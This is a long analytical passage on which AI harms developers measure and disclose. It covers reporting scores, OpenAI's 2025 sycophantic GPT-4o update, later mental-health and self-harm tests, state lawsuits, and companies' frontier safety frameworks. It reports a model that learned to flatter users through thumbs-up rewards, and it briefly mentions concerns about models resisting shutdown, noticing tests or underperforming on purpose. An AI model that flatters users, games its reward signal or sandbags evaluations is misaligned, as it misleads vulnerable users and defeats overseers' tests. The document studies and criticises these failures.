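Developers differed widely, and a company that reported one harm well might ignore another. These are average scores for reports published at release:

| Developer | Releases | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Labour |
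|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.0 |
| Google | 15 | 1.13 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.0 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### Did outsiders really do so much better?

Across all seven harms, developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers selected and scored the two groups. They scored every developer's report on all seven harms and gave a zero for any harm it left out. But they found third-party papers by searching for terms such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon". A paper found by searching for "stereotype" was bound to discuss stereotypes, and it did not get a zero for leaving out carbon.

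The published tables allow a rough correction. Developers' reports at release averaged about 0.56 (the 0.77 seems to include later reports, which tended to be fuller). Without the zeros, which mark harms that developers did not mention, the average rises to about 1.7. Those omissions therefore account for more than half of the gap between 0.56 and the outsiders' 2.64. When developers did cover a harm, they still gave less detail than outsiders, but the difference was much smaller.

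Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the developer, its country and the year. First-party reports still scored clearly lower on six of the seven harms, but the regression can't correct for the effect of the search terms. They write in the main text that the gap holds for all seven harms, but the regression showed no clear difference for labour because there were no third-party sources on it. Outsiders who can test a model for stereotypes through its public interface still can't see what a contractor pays its data labellers.

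The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not the test's quality, so a developer could get 3 for a thorough account of a poor bias test. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that nobody can judge a test's quality until its developer has described it.

### What the quarterly figures can support

Four models averaged 2.25 points for reporting on environmental cost in the third quarter of 2022, while eleven models averaged 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. These averages correspond to totals of nine points and two points, so at least three of the four early reports must have included some information about environmental cost, compared with at most two of the eleven later ones.

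That is a striking drop, but the numbers are tiny. Suppose exactly three early reports and two later ones covered the subject. If chance alone had scattered those five among the fifteen, three or more would have landed in the early group about 8% of the time. Anyone who picks a very high quarter and a very low one will also exaggerate a trend. Combining the quarters into years, weighted by the number of models, gives steadier figures:

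| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Labour | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

Environmental reporting still falls when the data are treated this way. Reuel and colleagues date the fall to after the third quarter of 2023, but in these averages most of it had happened by then. Labour reporting also fell, though it started from a very low level and the evidence comes from only a handful of reports.

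The trend for bias is less certain. The average score rose from 0.32 for 22 models in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for 11 models in the third, its highest since early 2023. Companies may have started to take bias more seriously, but a different mix of developers could also have produced the rise. Alibaba averaged 0.0 for bias over ten releases and Google averaged 2.0 over fifteen, so a quarter with more Google models and fewer Alibaba ones would have a higher average even if neither company had changed.

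Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, its 2022 language model, and for the first two generations of Llama. For its most recent release in the dataset, it mentioned such tests only vaguely. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These cases are better evidence than the quarterly averages are that some companies reported less about bias.

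### Energy: a harm that developers knew how to report

Energy use is a good test of whether companies report less because measurement is difficult. Developers were already publishing energy figures in 2022, so they had a workable method. Energy measurements also stay useful as models improve, whereas a bias benchmark can become too easy for new models. The problem hadn't been solved either, since developers were still using large amounts of electricity to train and run their models.

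Emissions can be hard to calculate. An interviewee at a for-profit company pointed out that they depend on where a data centre gets its power, and that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code. This might explain why a company that rents its computers doesn't publish a carbon figure, but it can't explain a score of zero, because a developer could earn 1 by naming its chips and how long they ran.

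The cost of reporting is no better an explanation. Academic groups averaged 1.50 for environmental cost and non-profits 1.33, compared with 0.59 for companies, which generally have far more money. There were only eight academic models and twelve non-profit ones, so the exact averages mean little, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if developers didn't report because they couldn't afford to.

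Meta must have kept reporting throughout, because its average of 2.75 over eight releases amounts to 22 of a possible 24 points. Anthropic scored zero on all nine of its releases, so part of the overall decline came from newer developers that had never adopted the practice. Meta and Anthropic are both American companies that build large language models, so the difference between them is hard to explain by technical difficulty or national law.

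Secrecy is a more promising explanation. Competitors can use chip types and running times to estimate how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI withheld details of the hardware and the amount of training compute from its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In the regression, developers that let anyone download their models had nearly twice the odds of a higher environmental score, though the estimate was uncertain. Meta released most of its models this way, while Anthropic released none.

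Reputation may be another reason. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a Canadian company called the environment a touchy subject and said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Incentives such as secrecy and reputation fit the energy case better than Lynn Eden's account of the war planners does, because AI developers already had a method and many chose not to use it.

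Google and Mistral published environmental information about Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large between about six months and a year and a half after releasing them. This is further evidence that the companies could produce such figures. A company that scored zero when it released a model may therefore have published a measurement later, but by then many customers had already chosen a model.

### What ten interviewees said about motives

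The interviews, held in autumn 2025, are the study's main evidence on why developers report some harms and not others. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies test models to find out how much risk they are taking on.

Several people contrasted bias with sensitive content. The model designer said that sensitive content gets very intensive testing, especially at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, while bias gets some attention but isn't a priority. The designer added that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The US government had by then turned away from bias as a concern. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic language because it already has a place in "the corporate risk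 management model", and that they see bias and unequal performance as less of a risk to their reputation.

The researcher's remark describes a shared category, reputational risk, as well as an incentive. A company's first list of these risks may reflect what was embarrassing at the time. Once toxic language is on the list, someone has the job of testing for it, and the test can continue without anyone arguing for it again. Unequal performance across languages may later embarrass the company just as much, but someone first has to persuade colleagues to add it to the list.

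Interviewees also said that companies report less on these harms because they are harder to measure. One said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the tester has settled on a particular culture, while the other harms are "fairly nebulous". The university researcher said that no evaluations exist for bias because it depends so much on context. Taken literally, this is wrong, since OpenAI had published several measurements of bias with GPT-3 in 2020, and the dataset contains 465 third-party evaluations of bias. The researcher may have meant, more reasonably, that none of these tests shows how a model will treat people in a particular setting, such as a hiring office.

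The interviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts. They showed interviewees charts of the trends before asking them to explain the trends, which may have prompted them to come up with reasons that played little part in the companies' decisions. One of the researchers then chose which quotations to use. The remarks show that some insiders see commercial and political motives at work, but not how common those motives are.

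A company that "downplays" bias may still be testing for it. Reuel and colleagues measured only what developers reported. The interviewers asked about unpublished tests, but the paper gives no count of them. The difference matters for any claim about culture, because a company that tests for bias and hides the results plainly sees it as a problem, whereas one that stopped testing may not.

### Are labour and privacy too hard to report?

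Reuel and colleagues treat labour and privacy differently from energy. They argue that developers report little on these two subjects because reliable methods are lacking, which makes even well-intentioned efforts difficult. An interviewee at a French company supported this, calling the design of new frameworks "incredibly time consuming".

This explanation is hard to accept for labour. A developer doesn't need a benchmark to report how many people labelled its data, which countries they worked in and what they earned. The paper's own appendix lists three sets of standards for this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute and guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. A company that hires labellers through a contractor may not know what they earn, but it could require that information in the contract. Lack of interest, or fear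 of what the figures would show, seems a better explanation.

Privacy is harder to judge because both the difficulty of testing and developers' incentives could discourage reporting, and these data can't separate the two. Researchers have published methods for extracting memorised text from language models since at least 2021, and the dataset includes 162 third-party evaluations of privacy. Google averaged 1.27 for privacy at release, so a large developer can say something useful about it. But failing to recover personal information in a test doesn't show that a more skilful attacker would also fail, and recovering some could expose the developer to legal action.

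Reuel and colleagues' data also can't show whether companies moved effort from social harms to catastrophic ones. They left out reports by testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those reports covered subjects outside the seven harms, such as biosecurity. System cards may have gained pages on biological weapons and lost pages on bias, but someone would have to score both subjects in the same way to find out whether one displaced the other.

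### Outside researchers also prefer tests that are easy to run

Commercial incentives may not fully explain which tests get built, because researchers with nothing to sell seem to choose similar ones. The January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues covers work from machine learning, language and fairness conferences as well as preprints, much of it from universities. About 68% of the benchmarks test isolated, single-turn exchanges, even though harms such as manipulation can build up over a long conversation. About 89% use a fixed set of data, and 79% mainly report the proportion of replies that pass or fail. An earlier count by Rauh and colleagues also found very few tests for audio or video.

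Cost and researchers' training probably both contribute to these habits. AI companies recruit many of their researchers from the same university departments, so they would probably favour such tests even without a commercial reason.

A simple pass rate can hide large differences between harms. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 83% of the requests for sexual content in one benchmark and 85% of those about violence or extremism. The two results look almost equally good. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, 5.93% of requests concerned sexual content and only 0.79% concerned violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occurred:

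- sexual content: (1 − 0.826) × 0.0593 = 0.0103, or about 1 request in 97
- violence or extremism: (1 − 0.847) × 0.0079 = 0.0012, or about 1 request in 830

By this estimate, users would receive unsuitable sexual content more than eight times as often. The collection isn't a representative sample of chatbot users. Frequency also doesn't show how bad each failure is, since one useful answer to a terrorist could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. Still, the calculation needs only one extra number for each harm, which a company has in its usage records.

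The review also includes an attempt to estimate a harm in dollars, using copyright as an example. Yu and colleagues started with a test in which attackers got GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce protected text about 0.6% of the time. They then factored in how often users try such attacks, how often a complaint ends up in court and how much American courts typically award. They estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users.

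The answer is so low partly because, on the figures used, only about one complaint in 500 leads to a lawsuit. The calculation therefore measures what copying would cost the company and leaves out the losses of authors who never sue. A firm that ranked all harms this way would give low priority to those whose victims can't afford a lawyer or don't know that a model has harmed them. Such victims would include many people affected by bias and most data labellers.

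### What companies and universities study

Published research is another way to compare companies with people who have no product to protect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted them into eight subjects.

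The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and research on bias came largely from universities. The claim in the paper's summary that only academics now study ethics and bias is too strong, because the chart behind it leaves out any category with fewer than ten papers. The language model gave each paper a single subject based on its title and abstract, so a paper on training a model to be less biased might count as alignment. The researchers also excluded system cards, where companies publish many of their test results.

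Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of them, compared with 6% of the universities'. These are some of the counts, with each institution credited for its share of a paper's authors:

| Area | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
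|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 |

Accuracy stands out because companies gave it about twice the share of their papers that universities did. They gave misinformation and medicine much smaller shares. Customers notice when a model invents facts or writes broken code, so a company that fixes these faults also improves its product. It gains less from finding out that its model helps people spread false stories. The pattern fits commercial incentives well, but the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

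The choice of search terms matters most for the behaviour category. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers in this group dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Their listed terms include "addictive" and "sycophancy" but nothing for companionship or emotional dependence, so the search could easily have missed papers on those subjects. Still, six company papers in five years is very few for a danger that DeepMind's own researchers had listed in 2021.

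Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology, which treats the model itself as the main source of danger. They did not test either explanation, and the results for universities count against both. Only 6% of university papers covered the high-risk areas, even though universities don't sell chatbots and most of their researchers don't belong to the AI safety community.

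Lack of data may explain much of this. Companies can see how people use their products, whereas academics mostly rely on public incidents and a few collections of leaked or donated conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give accredited researchers privacy-protected access to usage records. If academics had those records and still wrote mainly about models in isolation, their academic training would become the more likely explanation.

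## 2025: a flattering chatbot passes its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update had done well on the company's tests, although some staff who tried it by hand thought its behavior seemed off. OpenAI withdrew it within days and on 2 May published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

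### Four kinds of review

In the year before, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI described four kinds of review that a new version went through:

| Review | What OpenAI did | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran fixed sets of tests on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Had experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
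| Safety evaluations | Tested for help to malicious users, and for bad answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits | Users liked it |

Only the safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with malicious users, could block a launch. A model that praises everyone's plans gives such users no special help, so it could pass easily.

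### How thumbs-up ratings can teach flattery

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring each one with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

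An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can give a frank or a flattering answer to someone with a poor business plan. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. With the same scores, the result flips when the thumbs signal's weight passes about 29%.

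*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a related explanation from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company. Schulman thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn them.

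OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company did not publish the weights of its reward signals or compare the update with a version without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### What the staff already knew

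*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It traces the company's worries about vulnerable users to 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered sexual material, which is easier to define than emotional dependence.

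In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied dependence by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may also use chatbots more. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the idea aside, then took it up months later after reports of severe effects on some users.

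The April update, which staff called HH, was one of many candidate versions. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, saying that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing.

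Sycophancy had completed two of the five steps from a worry to a launch-blocking test. Staff had a name for it, the Model Spec included a rule against it, and a team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI had started the third step, a scored test, but had not finished it. Emotional reliance got slightly further, because researchers had measured it, but nobody had taken the fourth step of making that measurement part of the release process.

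OpenAI then had to choose between good scores and a few testers' doubts. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

### Incentives, categories or distrust of opinions?

HH had a commercial advantage. Four employees told the Times that users were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking usage closely in 2023, which was controversial at a company that had cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

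Lambert thinks the update was a simple training and testing error. After talking to leading people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, he wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is compatible with the employees' account, because the people who choose between finished versions may consider retention even if those who train the model don't.

OpenAI's categories were also not designed for a friendly chatbot that harms a willing user. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its blocking tests were mostly about users who want to hurt someone else. OpenAI later admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Lambert suggests that staff may overlook the average user because staff themselves use newer models and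 carefully written prompts.

But people at OpenAI had been discussing these harms for years, even though the company's official lists didn't include them. OpenAI also had an example to follow, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The decision fits a distrust of qualitative evidence. OpenAI asked whether it should hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and says researchers and engineers have a deep habit of trusting measurements over gut feeling. The habit is often sensible. Many models behave oddly, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers' earlier doubts turned out to be right.

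Still, OpenAI's staff applied different standards to different evidence. Some thought a month-long study of 981 people was too weak to justify a reminder to take a break, but an A/B test on a small number of users helped justify releasing HH. Although the A/B test may well have included more people, it measured what users liked, while the study measured how people were doing. Sheila Jasanoff's work on regulatory science would lead us to expect this difference in standards, because people often demand stronger proof when a finding could hold back a product.

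All three explanations probably contributed. Without a sycophancy score, the testers had only an opinion to set against the numbers, which came largely from what users enjoyed. The study of emotional reliance helps separate the explanations, because OpenAI had a name for that harm and data on it, and still did little for months. A missing category or a dislike of qualitative evidence doesn't explain that delay well. Incentives and the safety researchers' weak position relative to the product team are more plausible causes.

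The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding, a choice close to what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

### From a promise to a score

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination (inventing facts), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would accept proxy measurements or qualitative evidence of these problems.

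OpenAI included a sycophancy score in the system card for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch, quotes the results. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. The review also reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early tests. OpenAI had gone from no deployment test for sycophancy to a published score in a little over three months, so technical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle to measuring it earlier.

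OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, according to a passage of the card that Willison quotes. If the same grader produced both the training and test scores, some of the improvement may show only that the model had learned what the grader disliked. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the related worry that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that is harder to notice.

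In October OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people are based on the 800 million weekly users the Times reported.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
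| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The groups overlap, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. They are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI warned. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It would flag about 0.16% of all users, most of whom would show no such signs. Mental health professionals interviewed by the Times worried instead that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because perhaps 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

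OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs on every new model. It scored the August version of GPT-5 retrospectively and compared it with an October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable replies:

- emotional reliance: 50.7% in August, 97.6% in October
- mental health: 27.3% in August, 92.6% in October

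The early scores were low partly because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The improvement was smaller on other measures. On the mental health test, unacceptable replies fell by about 90%, but OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real conversations. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the October version than from GPT-4o. These comparisons use different baselines and conversations, so the figures needn't match, but the test score makes the problem look closer to solved than the other figures do.

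More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. When they rated the same replies, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI adopted the tests despite this disagreement, so it did not need a perfect measure to start.

### When a score gets worse

By 2026 OpenAI was testing its models in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies, and scoring every reply. This was a better proxy than a single answer, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, compares five of its main models on the share of replies that followed its policies:

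| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best mental health score and the worst self-harm score. On self-harm, 14.4% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, about six times the rate for GPT-5.4. The tests are deliberately hard, and these rates are far higher than in ordinary use.

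In August OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports a statistically significant increase in policy-breaking replies on the self-harm test, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new one. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

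The decision looks a lot like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one kind of review and reassuring data from users. The 2026 experiments were better evidence because OpenAI was looking for harmful replies rather than approval. But OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only about one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, so an experiment has to be very large to rule out an increase, and the card doesn't say how large these were. The release also seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good.

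OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next major model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests. Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, so such results can now delay a release.

Sycophancy has become less prominent in OpenAI's system cards. Neither GPT-5.6 card lists it in the table of contents, though OpenAI may test for it under another heading. The August card added tests for users under 18, covering topics such as eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance.

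### The states sue

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

State governments soon took up the issue. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that in about December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to do more about sycophantic and delusional outputs. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. That month, a coalition of 42 states also demanded records from the company. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that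 the states asked about sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and say the harms were foreseeable. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

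In its defence, OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people, including parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. All the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The company wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one firm. It also told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in OpenAI's own study.

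The states' claim that the harms were foreseeable could affect what companies measure. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Evidence that employees saw a danger coming would help anyone suing the company. A lawyer could conclude from this either that the company should test for a harm as soon as someone raises it, or that employees should avoid putting the worry in writing.

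### Culture, publicity or liability?

The dates suggest that publicity prompted the sycophancy test. OpenAI promised to change its reviews a week after the update, after users had complained loudly but months before Raine's parents sued. Its staff had already begun work on a test, but the company sped it up only after the public embarrassment.

Lawsuits may have had more influence on the mental health tests, though they didn't start the work. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was already telling colleagues about efforts to protect vulnerable users. When GPT-5 came out in early August, OpenAI said it was developing better tests for distress. Raine's parents sued later that month, and the tests appeared in October. Liability is most likely to have affected the tests for users under 18, because OpenAI first published them two months after Florida's lawsuit and the 42-state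 inquiry. The eight lawsuits of October 2026 came after all of these tests.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's culture changed. Employees sought Heidecke out after his June talk to say how much the work mattered to them, and some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. But in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the attached memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

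## 2025 to 2026: companies with similar models list different dangers

Any company with a popular chatbot would have faced pressures similar to OpenAI's, so OpenAI's handling of sycophancy doesn't show how much its culture mattered. Comparing companies can help, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build similar models, compete for many of the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers. If they list different dangers, the technology is unlikely to be the whole reason.

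### Five lists

The details for Anthropic, Meta and xAI come mainly from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers policies in force in 2025. The Google DeepMind row uses version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

| Company | Severe risks it tracks | What can stop a release | Other testing and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | A "High" rating on any of the three, until safeguards are adequate | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
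| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research | Missing safeguards, though the 2026 policy drops the unconditional promise to pause | Cyberattack, alignment, manipulation and model welfare |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; misalignment | The company's judgement that the remaining risk is unacceptable | Whether a model notices tests or underperforms on purpose |
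| Meta (2025 policy) | Cyberattack, including mass fraud; biological and chemical weapons | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if safeguards fail | Energy use |
| xAI (2025 policy) | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattack; loss of control | No firm rule; xAI "may" shut a system down | Released Grok 4 without the promised model card |

A company can list a risk without having a rule that would stop a release because of it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind called its levels for misalignment exploratory and set no rule for how much of that risk it would accept.

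All five companies track biological weapons, and all except Anthropic track cyberattacks. They may have reached similar conclusions separately, but they also copy one another. OpenAI said that Meta's framework helped shape its rules for choosing risks, and that two of its own internal reports paralleled Anthropic's. The companies' standards also depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI would also do so, but only if it announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor.

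Some differences follow from a company's business strategy. When Meta wrote its framework, it let anyone download most of its models. A rule that applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe suits that strategy, because a model rarely adds a unique danger when similar ones are already freely available.

### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk now qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

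OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many problems with persuasion needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where AI-generated content came from. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but severity is the most likely. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a manipulated election might cause neither. Difficulty of measurement is a less likely reason. OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, yet it kept them on a secondary list for further research, and it left persuasion off that list.

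Five months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2025) described the addition as applying its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. It also told Axios it had built new tests, some with human participants.

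The law probably explains part of this difference. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the final code was published, and Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after. In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back, but only in the separate framework it wrote to meet its legal duties.

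In that document, which sets no risk levels, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is new. Yet OpenAI had already been rating its models for persuasion under its 2023 framework, and gave GPT-4.5 a "medium" in February 2025. Under the old rules, a rating one step higher would have blocked a release, so dropping the persuasion category removed a possible obstacle. No published evidence shows that OpenAI dropped it for this reason.

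OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a campaign depends on fake accounts, repetition and a real audience, which are all hard to simulate. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns was inconclusive partly because its targets were simulated people. But monitoring can't delay a release, and a company could both test beforehand and monitor afterwards.

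Google DeepMind's definition is about misuse, and OpenAI's examples are all organised campaigns, so both companies mainly have in mind someone who uses a model to manipulate other people. Neither the definition nor the examples would have helped much with the version of ChatGPT that flattered its own users, which OpenAI released less than two weeks after dropping persuasion.

### Anthropic asks how its models are doing

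In May 2025 Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4, in case the model had experiences or interests that mattered morally. No law required this, and few customers had reason to ask for it.

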